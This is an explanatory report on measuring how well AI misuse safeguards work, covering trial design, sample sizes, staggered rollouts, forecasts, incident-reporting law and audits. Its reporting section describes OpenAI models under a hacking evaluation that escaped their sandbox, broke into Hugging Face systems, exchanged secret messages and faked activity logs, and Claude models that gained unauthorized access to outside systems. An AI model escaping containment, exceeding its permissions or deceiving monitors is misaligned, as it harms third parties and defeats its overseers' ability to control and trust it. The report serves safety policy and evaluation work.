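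Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that current safeguards hardly mitigate dangerous use, because 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty getting the information despite safeguards. That figure counts participants whose written responses gave no indication of difficulty. Some may have met a refusal without mentioning it, and others may never have asked anything that a safeguard would block. The figure is evidence that the safeguards did not stop most participants from working on the tasks, but it does not measure how much better participants would have done without safeguards.

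### A trial with three groups

To measure a safeguard's effect on task success, a trial needs a group with no AI, a group with the safeguarded model and a group with the same model unguarded. Let p_N, p_G and p_U be their success rates. Then

effect of the safeguard = p_G − p_U, and remaining uplift = p_G − p_N.

Suppose 6.6% succeed without AI, 10% with guarded AI and 21.6% with unguarded AI. The safeguard lowers the success rate by 11.6 percentage points and leaves an uplift of 3.4 points over no AI. A trial without the unguarded group would measure only the 3.4-point uplift, which could result from a strong safeguard on a dangerous model or a useless safeguard on a weak one. A trial also needs a group without AI, because if unguarded AI gives people no advantage, as on the core tasks in the laboratory trial, the safeguard has none to remove.

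Small versions of this trial exist. Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3* describes one from 2024 in which people using a model without safeguards answered harmful biology questions slightly more accurately and faster than people using only internet search. People using the model with safeguards showed no change in accuracy or speed.

In 2025, Anthropic divided 24 novices into three groups of eight and asked them for a written plan for acquiring a dangerous virus. One group had only the internet, one had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied a known way around them, and one had a model without safeguards. The group with the safeguarded model did no better than the internet-only group, and the group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. Because of technical problems, Anthropic gave the group with the safeguarded model an extra day, but that should have raised its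 scores, so it cannot explain why this group did worse than the one with the unguarded model.

This is better evidence about a safeguard than either of the larger 2026 studies, and it allows for an attacker who already has a bypass. But with groups of eight, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a considerable advantage for the safeguarded group over the internet group. Anthropic also cautions against assuming that other bypasses would reduce the model's usefulness as much as this one did.

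Much larger trials are feasible. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports on 527 participants who wrote attack plans with or without an unreleased Amazon model. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The plans covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and only the radiological ones improved enough to meet the study's criteria for uplift. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and in a retest the model no longer met the criteria. Giving the original and modified models to randomly chosen groups at the same time would have measured the effect of the changes more directly than this before-and-after comparison.

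Part of the Amazon design has the same weakness. One group wrote plans without AI on the first day and revised them with AI on the second, but no group revised its plans without AI. People often improve a plan when they return to it, so the gain from the first day to the second combines the effect of AI with the effect of extra time.

"Without the safeguard" also needs a precise definition, because a model may have several layers of protection. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, tested safeguards added to models that already refused some requests. Two combinations passed the main test, which required them to intervene sufficiently more often on risky biology questions than on harmless ones. In both, Claude Opus's own refusals produced a gap of 55.3 percentage points. The added safeguards narrowed it by 4.3 points in one and did not change it in the other. An evaluator who looked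 only at the final answers would have credited the added safeguards with the model's own refusals. Mahato does not treat this as a causal estimate. The added safeguards never saw the requests the model refused, and might have caught some of them. A trial that removes only the filter therefore measures what the filter adds to the refusals, which may be little even if the filter would work well alone.

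A safeguard's estimated effect also depends on which other tools participants can use. Suppose 15% of people would succeed with an open-weight model. If the trial bans such models, the safeguard may appear to cut success from 21.6% to 6.6%, a drop of 15 percentage points. If the trial allows them, participants whom the safeguard stops can switch, and success falls only to 15%, a drop of 6.6 points. Hong and colleagues blocked models from other vendors, which is sensible for measuring what particular models add, but a safeguard trial should allow every tool that an attacker could realistically use.

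A three-group trial designed this way solves the problem of having no comparison group when a safeguard reaches everyone at once, and it measures how much participants switch between tools. Because attacks are rare, it uses a surrogate outcome that is much closer to harm than blocked requests are. It captures less of how adversaries adapt, because participants can look for a bypass for a few weeks but are not part of a criminal market where people sell bypasses to each other.

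### How many people a trial needs

With the usual 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. To detect a rise from 6.6% to 21.6%, a trial needs about 80 people per group. To detect a halving from 6.6% to 3.3%, it needs about 670, because the difference between the rates is much smaller.

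| Success with unguarded AI | Success with guarded AI | People per group, 5% false-positive risk | People per group, 0.5% false-positive risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.6% | 6.6% | 80 | 140 |
| 21.6% | 14.1% | 400 | 690 |
| 6.6% | 3.3% | 670 | 1,140 |

In the top row, AI adds 15 points to a success rate of 6.6%, and the safeguard removes all of that gain. In the middle row, the safeguard removes half of it. The bottom row could describe a harder task, where 3.3% of people succeed without AI and AI without the safeguard doubles that rate. The last column follows *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which sets a stricter standard of 0.5% for new causal claims.

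These numbers depend on guesses about success rates, which can be badly wrong. Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. So few people in either group completed them that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A pilot study large enough to estimate the basic success rate would reduce this risk.

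Showing that a safeguard removes all the uplift is harder than showing that it has an effect. If 6.6% of participants succeed in both the no-AI group and the guarded-AI group, a trial with 80 people per group would estimate the difference as zero, give or take 7.7 points, so it could not rule out that guarded AI still provides half of the original 15-point advantage.

Counting completed steps gives more information per person than counting only the people who finish. But in the laboratory trial, the AI group was ahead at nearly every step and did not finish the core tasks more often. A safeguard's effect on early steps may therefore overstate its effect on the final result.

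The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to an essay on its lessons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. That is about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, three groups of 80 would cost $3 million and three groups of 670 about $25 million. Larger trials should cost less than this, because many costs are fixed. According to the essay, skilled staff are a greater constraint than money, since the trial occupied a team of four for more than a year.

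### Contamination and new models

People in the control group, who are not given AI, may use it anyway. In the laboratory trial, 4 of 76 admitted to occasional use, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Such use would matter more in a trial that people completed at home. Suppose 30% of the control group used unguarded AI as much as the AI group did. A true rise from 6.6% to 21.6% would appear as a rise from 11.1% to 21.6%, and the trial would need about 190 people per group instead of 80.

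In a trial of a safeguard, participants given guarded AI might borrow an unguarded account or learn a bypass from someone else. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends randomizing at the level where people influence one another. If classmates share answers, for example, researchers should assign whole classes. They need more participants when they do this, because classmates tend to have similar results.

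Models also change during a trial. Four frontier models came out during the laboratory trial, and Hong and colleagues gave the AI group access to new ones from the three vendors in the study. This kept the trial realistic, but the result is an average over a changing set of models. The guidelines instead recommend using one model version throughout, which defines the safeguard clearly but makes the result go out of date sooner. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had worked on such trials. The paper describes two emerging solutions, standard libraries of tasks and testing systems that track model versions. Both would make it easier to repeat a trial on a new model.

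The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, more than nine months before the release of Fable 5, so its 5.2% completion rate is a poor guide to what novices can do with current models. The METR essay proposes large trials about every six months, with quicker benchmark tests for models released in between. If the need were urgent, a trial could run continuously and recruit new participants as models came out. The proposal works only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after a trial finds a problem, which excludes open-weight models.

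Some results can carry over to an updated safeguard without a new trial. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) studies this problem for systems that advise decision-makers, such as software that alerts doctors to patients at risk, and its reasoning can be adapted to filters. Suppose a filter gives every request a risk score, and a trial compares no filter with one that blocks scores above 70. An analyst can use that trial to estimate the effect of blocking only scores above 80, because the group with the filter provides data on blocking those requests and the group without it provides data on answering the rest.

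The trial gives only a range for the effect of a stricter filter that blocks scores above 60, because neither group had requests between 60 and 70 blocked. If those requests decide the outcome for 10% of participants, those participants' success rate under the stricter filter could be anything from 0% to 100%. The overall success rate is then uncertain by 10 points, which is most of the 15-point effect in the example. Including a very strict filter in the original trial would supply the missing data, and Chen and Oberst likewise recommend testing several models at once.

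Even then, the method assumes that people respond to a blocked request the same way under each filter, or that their response changes in a known direction as the filter becomes more accurate. Attackers may break this assumption, for example by giving up after a strict filter refuses them repeatedly but rephrasing after a loose one refuses them once. A stronger underlying model is a greater problem, because it can give answers that no participant in the old trial received.

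### Randomizing the timing or strictness of a safeguard

A developer can also randomize a safeguard among its real users. Suppose it plans to introduce a filter in 20 countries and picks ten at random to get it in March, while the others get it in June. Until June, common shocks affect both groups equally on average, and which countries get the filter first does not depend on how much misuse they have. With only 20 countries, the groups may still differ by chance, but comparing each country's misuse with its own earlier level would reduce the resulting error.

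Delaying a safeguard leaves people unprotected. In the earlier example, safeguards avert $15 million of damage a year. Withholding them from half of users for three months would allow almost $1.9 million of additional damage if damage is proportional to the number of unprotected users.

The harm could be far greater for catastrophic risks. Suppose safeguards keep the annual risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3% instead of 1.5%, the two figures from the earlier survey of biosecurity experts. The same three-month experiment would then raise the probability of an epidemic by 0.15 percentage points, adding 150 expected deaths. Researchers would also learn almost nothing about the safeguards' effect on that risk, because the experiment would almost certainly end without an epidemic.

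Varying a safeguard's strictness is easier to justify than removing it. A developer could keep its current filter for half of accounts and give the other half a stricter one, so nobody would have less protection than before. It could also stagger a change it has already judged safe. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier in August, it could have done so for a random half of accounts a month before the rest. The delay would have left some researchers with unnecessary refusals for another month, but it would have added no risk that Anthropic had not already accepted. Such experiments measure the effect of a change in strictness, which may be small even when the effect of having a filter is large.

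Spillovers remain a problem, and randomizing accounts within one service can make them worse. Suppose there would be 20 misuse incidents per 1,000 accounts without a filter, and a filter stops all misuse from the half of accounts that have it. If 60% of the blocked misuse moves to unfiltered accounts, those accounts will have 32 incidents per 1,000. The filter would then appear to prevent 32 incidents per 1,000 accounts, although only 20 would have occurred without it.

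A developer can detect this movement by also randomizing the share of accounts in each country that have the filter. In the same example, unfiltered accounts would have 23 incidents per 1,000 in countries where 20% of accounts are filtered, and 68 where 80% are. If nobody moved, both figures would be 20. Assigning the filter to whole countries would prevent most of this movement, although some people would pretend to be elsewhere. Neither design measures how many people move to another company or to an open-weight model. Countries still waiting for the filter may also benefit from its use abroad.

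Planned staggering therefore deals mainly with the lack of a control group, and only partly with displacement. It can also reveal some adaptation, because in any month after June the developer can compare countries where attackers have had different amounts of time to find a bypass. But attackers in the March countries may already have published a bypass by June, and those in the June countries may act early if they know the filter is coming. The method works for frequent misuse that the developer can count, and is little help with rare catastrophes.

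### Forecasts registered before a decision

When an experiment is impossible, forecasters can estimate the counterfactual in advance. Before a developer decides whether to adopt a filter, the forecasters record how much harm they expect in the next year with the filter and without it. The record should specify the outcome, the period and the method of measurement.

Suppose forecasters expect 40 serious incidents without the filter and 20 with it. The developer adopts the filter, and 22 incidents happen. The forecasts imply that the filter averted 18. Because the forecasters registered the 40 beforehand, supporters and critics of the filter cannot change it afterwards to make the filter look more or less effective. According to the METR essay, predictions made before the laboratory trial were a very useful reference point for interpreting it.

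Suppose one forecaster expects 20 incidents in a year with a filter and 40 without it, while another expects 20 either way. If the filter is used all year, nobody can check the forecast of 40, so both forecasters receive the same score even though they disagree about whether the filter prevents harm.

The laboratory trial shows how far off the unchecked forecast can be. Experts and people with strong forecasting records had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. Because Hong and colleagues ran both groups, they could score both predictions. If they had given AI to everyone, they could have compared only the actual 5.2% with the predicted 12%, and might have concluded that AI reduced success by 6.8 points. The observed difference between the groups was 1.4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

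Forecasts can also mislead when they are correct, because the decision itself may carry information about the threat. Suppose the threat is equally likely to be high or low. A high threat causes 40 incidents without a safeguard and 20 with it, and a low threat causes 10 without it and 5 with it. A regulator with private intelligence requires the safeguard 80% of the time when the threat is high and 20% of the time when it is low. If forecasters know this, they should expect

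0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17

incidents if the regulator requires the safeguard, and

0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16

if it does not. The safeguard appears to add an incident even though it always halves harm. The forecasts are accurate, but they compare a year in which the threat is probably high with one in which it is probably low.

Choosing by lottery whether to require the safeguard would solve this problem, because the decision would be unrelated to the threat. The correct forecasts would then be 12.5 incidents with the safeguard and 25 without it. Only some decisions need to be made this way. A developer that makes 100 similar decisions a year about filter settings could register a forecast for each option in every decision, then settle 20 of the decisions by lottery, ten each way. Forecasters would predict what happens under each option if the lottery decides, and the developer would score them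 on those 20 cases. The forecast for the option not taken would still go unchecked in each case, but the developer would learn how accurate the forecasters are on average for both options.

In the example, ten decisions of each kind would give an average reduction of 12.5 incidents, with a margin of error of about 11. If forecasters could tell which cases involved a high threat, comparing each result with its forecast would cut the margin to about 4, because differences in the threat would no longer add to the error.

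Developers would probably agree to randomize only those decisions in which either choice seemed reasonable. Forecasters who predict the results of those decisions well may do worse on a safeguard against catastrophe, for which almost every year will pass without an event to score. Forecasts can substitute for the missing control group, but they are judgments, and only randomized decisions can test them for both options. Forecasters can also allow for displacement and adaptation by predicting total harm across all developers and open-weight models, but someone would have to count that total to score the forecast.

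## Records that would make harm and displacement countable

Staggered safeguards and registered forecasts are useful only if someone counts the harm, and existing reporting rules can miss even a major incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, with their usual restrictions reduced or switched off. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing, reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the link between their isolated test environment and the internet, got out, and inferred that the model-sharing site Hugging Face might hold the test answers. Between July 9 and 13, they carried out about 17,600 hacking actions and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

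California already required developers to report serious AI incidents. But a state official said at the hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold," according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The public learned about the break-in from the two companies' announcements.

### Why California's law did not apply

The law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect in January 2026. Its text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

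- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The law reserves this term for single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law exempts evaluations designed to elicit this behavior.

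There were no reports that the break-in hurt anyone or did damage on that scale, which rules out the first three. The fourth is less clear. The law exempts only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and this one measured hacking, although KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. In late August, after the hearing, METR and the research group Redwood Research reported that OpenAI's agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks like an attempt to get around monitoring. Deciding whether it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk takes judgment, and developers make that judgment first when they decide what to report.

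OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. This would include the Hugging Face break-in, but might not include a separate case that KQED describes, in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

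The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 18, goes further by asking officials for advice on a definition that includes a range of loss-of-control incidents, including those large developers had recently reported. The resulting recommendations, released on November 18, would expand incident reporting and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They are not yet law. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

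### Reporting rules in December 2026

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarizes the deadlines in California, New York and the European Union. The EU deadlines come from a code of practice that explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and others have signed the code. Enforcement began in August 2026.

| Rules | Type of incident | Deadline |
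|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
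| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Illinois has also enacted a law on advanced AI that includes incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit the Hugging Face case better than anything in SB 53. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research or development before putting them on the market. Only one of OpenAI's two models was already public, so the duty may not have applied to the other.

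California has yet to provide an official count. Cal OES, the state's emergency office, has a reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, that lists what developers and the public can submit but gives no totals. From January 1, 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized, combined figures. The first report could show no critical incidents, even though the governor's November announcement refers to dozens in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. A zero might also reflect poor compliance. The chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

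### One definition for incidents and near misses

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident as an event that caused harm or could have done so, which includes near misses. Counting near misses makes rare harms easier to study. By the earlier calculation, if models break into an outside company once a year, detecting that a safeguard halved the rate takes about 46 years of records before the safeguard and another 46 after it. If models also escape their test environments 50 times a year without harming anyone, counting those escapes cuts each period to about 11 months.

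As with any surrogate outcome, this works only if the safeguard reduces harmful and harmless escapes by the same proportion.

Developers also need to apply the definition in the same way. Two companies can check whether a model entered a system it had no permission to use, but they could easily disagree about whether an event showed a greater catastrophic risk. The rules should specify the unit of counting too, because the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined, could count as one incident or 700. Recording both the incident and the number of agents would let analysts use either count.

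SB 53 requires the state's form to cover the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. To study safeguards, an analyst would also need to know which model version was involved, which safeguards were active and how someone discovered the incident. Developers hold most of this information, and the state could add these items to the form. Even complete reports would describe only what happened with the safeguards in place.

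### Estimating incidents that nobody recorded

Two overlapping databases can give a rough idea of how many incidents are missing from both. Suppose database A lists 60 incidents in a year, database B lists 40, and 12 are in both. A therefore contains 12 of B's 40 incidents, or 30%. If A's 60 incidents are also 30% of all incidents, the total is

60 × 40 / 12 = 200.

The databases together list 88 different incidents, so about 112 are in neither. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them and seeing what share of the next catch has marks.

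The estimate is imprecise when the overlap is small. With 200 incidents and databases of this size, the overlap could easily be 9 or 15 by chance, which would give estimates of 267 or 160. Matching errors can also distort the estimate. If an analyst fails to match three of the incidents that appear in both databases, the overlap falls from 12 to 9 and the estimate rises to 267.

The method also assumes that being in one database makes an incident no more likely to be in the other. This is doubtful for public AI databases, which draw mainly on news reports and so favor the same publicized cases. In the example below, the true total is 440 incidents, and each database includes half of the publicized ones but few of the others.

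| Type of incident | True number | In A | In B | In both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicized | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Little-known | 400 | 40 | 20 | 2 | 400 |
| All together | 440 | 60 | 40 | 12 | 200 |

Half of B's incidents are publicized ones, which A is especially likely to contain. A therefore has 30% of B's incidents but only 14% of all incidents, so assuming that it has 30% of all incidents makes the estimated total too low. Estimating publicized and little-known incidents separately gives the right total here, but the estimate for little-known incidents then depends on just two matches. It would be 800 with one match and 267 with three.

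Databases with different sources should have less of this bias. For example, one database could collect reports from developers and the other from victims. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, so each company could have reported the incident without knowing about the other's role. But comparing databases cannot reveal incidents that had no chance of entering either one, such as an escape that the developer kept secret and nobody else noticed.

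### When a new duty to report looks like a rise in harm

Suppose voluntary databases record 100 incidents in 2026 and 80 in 2027 under the same rules, a fall of 20%. A new reporting duty also starts in January 2027, and developers file 300 official reports that year. Without the voluntary count for 2027, the only comparison would be between 100 database incidents and 300 official reports, and harm would appear to have tripled.

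Because both counts cover 2027, they also provide a conversion factor. The official count that year was 3.75 times the voluntary one (300 / 80), so the new duty would probably have produced about 375 reports in 2026. The fall from 375 to 300 is again 20%.

This correction fails if the reporting duty changes the voluntary count. Some people might stop submitting incidents to the voluntary database because they assume the government already has them. The count could then fall from 100 to 80 without any reduction in harm. Or journalists might find new stories in official reports, which would raise the count.

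California will face this problem if it widens its definition in 2027. It could ask developers to mark whether each incident would also have met the original definition, which would produce a count under each definition from one set of reports. Both counts could still rise because developers searched harder. For example, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed its past evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. If reports give the date an incident happened, the date someone found it and the reason for the search, an analyst can assign it to the right period and see how much of a rise comes from such reviews.

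### Usage figures as denominators

Incidents can increase because people use AI more. Suppose a developer records 50 incidents in 10 million agent tasks one year and 75 in 30 million the next, after adding a safeguard. The rate falls from 5 to 2.5 per million tasks. At the old rate, 30 million tasks would have produced 150 incidents, so the safeguard seems to have averted 75.

That conclusion depends on what the extra tasks were. If all 20 million were routine office work with no risk of an incident, the developer should have expected 50 incidents without the safeguard, and the 75 that happened are 25 more than expected. The denominator therefore has to count activity that could lead to the harm in question. For break-ins by models under test, a suitable denominator would be the number of hacking evaluations that developers run with restrictions off. Without that number, outsiders cannot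 tell whether OpenAI's escape happened once in a hundred evaluations or once in a million.

Developers already have most of these figures and could give them to a regulator as ranges if exact numbers are sensitive. When a safeguard reaches everyone at once, usage figures let analysts adjust for growth in use, but not for the effect of a more capable model.

### Dated logs of safeguard changes

In the Grok case, nobody outside the company knew when the filters took effect, so outsiders could not tell how much of the fall in sexualized images came from the announced ban. A dated log of filter changes would have helped. Suppose a filter cuts incidents from ten a day to four, but the developer announces it ten days after switching it on. An analyst who compares the 30 days before the announcement with the 30 days after will include ten filtered days in the "before" period. The average for that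 period is then eight a day instead of ten, and the filter appears to prevent four incidents a day instead of six.

A useful log would record every change to a filter, a refusal policy or account monitoring, along with the accounts and countries affected. It would also record model releases and changes in detection, because these can change the count of harms at the same time as a safeguard does. If a developer introduced a filter to different countries on different days for technical reasons, outsiders could use the log to find a comparison group they would otherwise miss. Researchers studying adversaries who adapt could use it to measure how long each version of a safeguard lasted before someone found a way around it.

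SB 53 requires only part of this. Large developers must publish any material change to their general safety framework within 30 days and give a reason for it. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. A developer can retrain a filter many times without triggering either requirement.

Developers would have to keep the logs, and outside auditors could check them against the software. The faked activity records in the July incident show why a system under test should not be able to edit the log. But when a developer releases a model and its safeguards on the same day, even an accurate log can't be used to separate the safeguards' effects from the model's.

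### Matching cases across developers

To measure displacement, someone has to follow misuse from one company to another. Suppose developer A bans 1,000 users, and a trusted intermediary compares their email addresses and payment details with those of new accounts at developer B. Within a month, 150 of the banned users have opened an account at B. Of 1,000 similar users whom A did not ban, 50 have opened one. The ban therefore led about 100 more users to open an account at B, or 10% of those banned.

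People who want to hide will change their details, so the true figure is probably higher. The intermediary could test its matching with planted accounts that change their details in the ways real offenders do. If it matched 40% of them, the estimate would rise to 250 moves, or 25%. Counting how many of those people then misuse B's assistant would help estimate the share of blocked misuse that reappears at a competitor, which the earlier calculations lacked.

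Matching also prevents double counting. If three developers each report the same fraud ring, adding up their reports gives three operations instead of one. Air safety offers a precedent for combining reports. Wei and Heim describe a study that estimated that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reached the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Reports from air traffic staff made up 7% of the database and added information to another 7% of its records, which other sources had also reported.

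Bird strikes in aviation are easier to count than AI misuse, because each one involves one aircraft at one time and nobody is trying to disguise it. An industry body or a regulator could run a similar system for recording AI misuse, but it would find careless offenders more often than skilled ones. It would also lose track of anyone who moved to an open-weight model.

### Downloads and use of open-weight models

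Hosting sites can publish dated download counts for each version of an open-weight model, including versions that no longer refuse requests. If downloads of those versions, but not of ordinary ones, jumped in the week after several companies tightened their filters, that would be some evidence of displacement. But a single download can serve thousands of people, automated systems can download the same file repeatedly, and copies passed between users never appear in the count. Cloud companies that run these models for customers could also publish usage figures, but those would not cover models that people run on their own computers.

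Investigators may be able to provide better evidence by recording which model offenders used. Suppose police and security firms examine 200 AI-assisted scams and identify the model in 80 of them, and 30 of those 80 involved an open-weight model. That is 37.5% of the identified cases, but the share of all 200 could be from 15%, if none of the other 120 involved an open-weight model, to 75%, if all of them did. Identifying the model in another 60 cases would halve the width of this range.

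Displacement to open-weight models will remain harder to measure than displacement between companies, even if everyone who holds useful records shares them. A developer may never hear about misuse of a model that someone else downloaded. Reporting laws also help little. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and only encourages developers to report incidents involving other models.

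### Audits that use the same method each time

An audit repeated every few months can show whether a safeguard is holding up against adversaries who adapt. Each time, auditors should retry a stored set of known bypasses, and testers of similar skill to those in earlier audits should get the same amount of time to find new ones.

Suppose a filter blocks 60% of the stored bypasses in January and 95% in July, but new testers need ten hours on average to get through it both times. The developer has fixed most of the known weaknesses without making the filter any harder for new testers to defeat. An audit that used only the stored bypasses would have reported a large improvement. If testers have better AI tools in July, those tools also affect the July average. Auditors can separate the tools' effect from changes in the filter by giving some of the July testers the January tools.

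The EU code comes closest to requiring such audits. Kodama and Chen explain that developers should engage independent evaluators for new models unless a model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one, or safer. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with the model, possibly including a version with minimal safeguards. An auditor with both versions could compare their performance in each audit.

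SB 53 does not require outside audits. An earlier California bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required them every year. The September order called for advice on placing independent verification organizations inside large developers to carry out periodic audits. It also set a deadline of May 1, 2027, for the state to set criteria for recognizing these organizations.

An audit that depends on a developer's permission may not cover the most important question, which is how well the safeguards work. Mission Local reports that OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine only 18 days of activity, although the company had noticed irregularities as early as May. The researchers also agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. Even an unrestricted audit would not show how many people attempt an attack or what they do after a refusal, so the other records would still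 be needed.

### Cost, secrecy and other objections

If developers object to the cost of reporting every near miss, they could report each one briefly and have investigators examine a random sample in depth. If investigators found that 50 of 500 randomly chosen near misses were serious, they could estimate that about 1,000 of all 10,000 were serious, give or take 260. Matching accounts and repeating audits would cost more, and sampling would help less because small samples contain few skilled attackers.

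A harder problem is that penalties can discourage reporting. Wei and Heim studied nine safety-critical industries in the United States and found that few reporting systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies responsible, because the two goals favor opposing designs. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, but its 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that looks less carefully has less to report. Aviation relies heavily on separate voluntary channels, and the Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight for different groups of workers. California could add a confidential channel for near misses and keep penalties for hiding serious harm.

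Companies also worry about trade secrets. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from public records requests and lets developers redact the documents they publish, as long as they keep the full versions for five years. But these protections weaken the data. If the state reports 12 incidents for 2027 and a major safeguard began in July, readers cannot tell from the yearly total whether nine happened before it and three after, or the reverse. Approved researchers would need confidential access to the dated reports to find out. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law's purpose as generating evidence for future policy, but yearly totals alone would provide little evidence about safeguards.

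Privacy is the main objection to matching accounts, since a mistake could put an innocent person on a list of suspected criminals. An intermediary that measures displacement only needs to release totals, such as the 100 additional moves in the example, and can delete the personal details afterward. Developers should not use the matches to ban people, because some matches will be wrong and bans would give offenders more reason to change their details. Reporting on pesticide injuries already combines information from doctors, hospitals and poison control centers, which also have to protect sensitive records.

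Detailed incident records could help attackers. The nuclear industry has the same concern, yet the International Atomic Energy Agency runs three incident reporting systems, for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. The comparison is imperfect because readers may be able to use a published bypass of an AI safeguard within minutes, but they cannot try out a reactor's weakness from home. Developers could give regulators the full details immediately and publish only the date and type of incident until they have fixed the weakness. With an open-weight model, copies without the fix will stay in use, so the bypass method should probably remain confidential even after the incident count becomes public.
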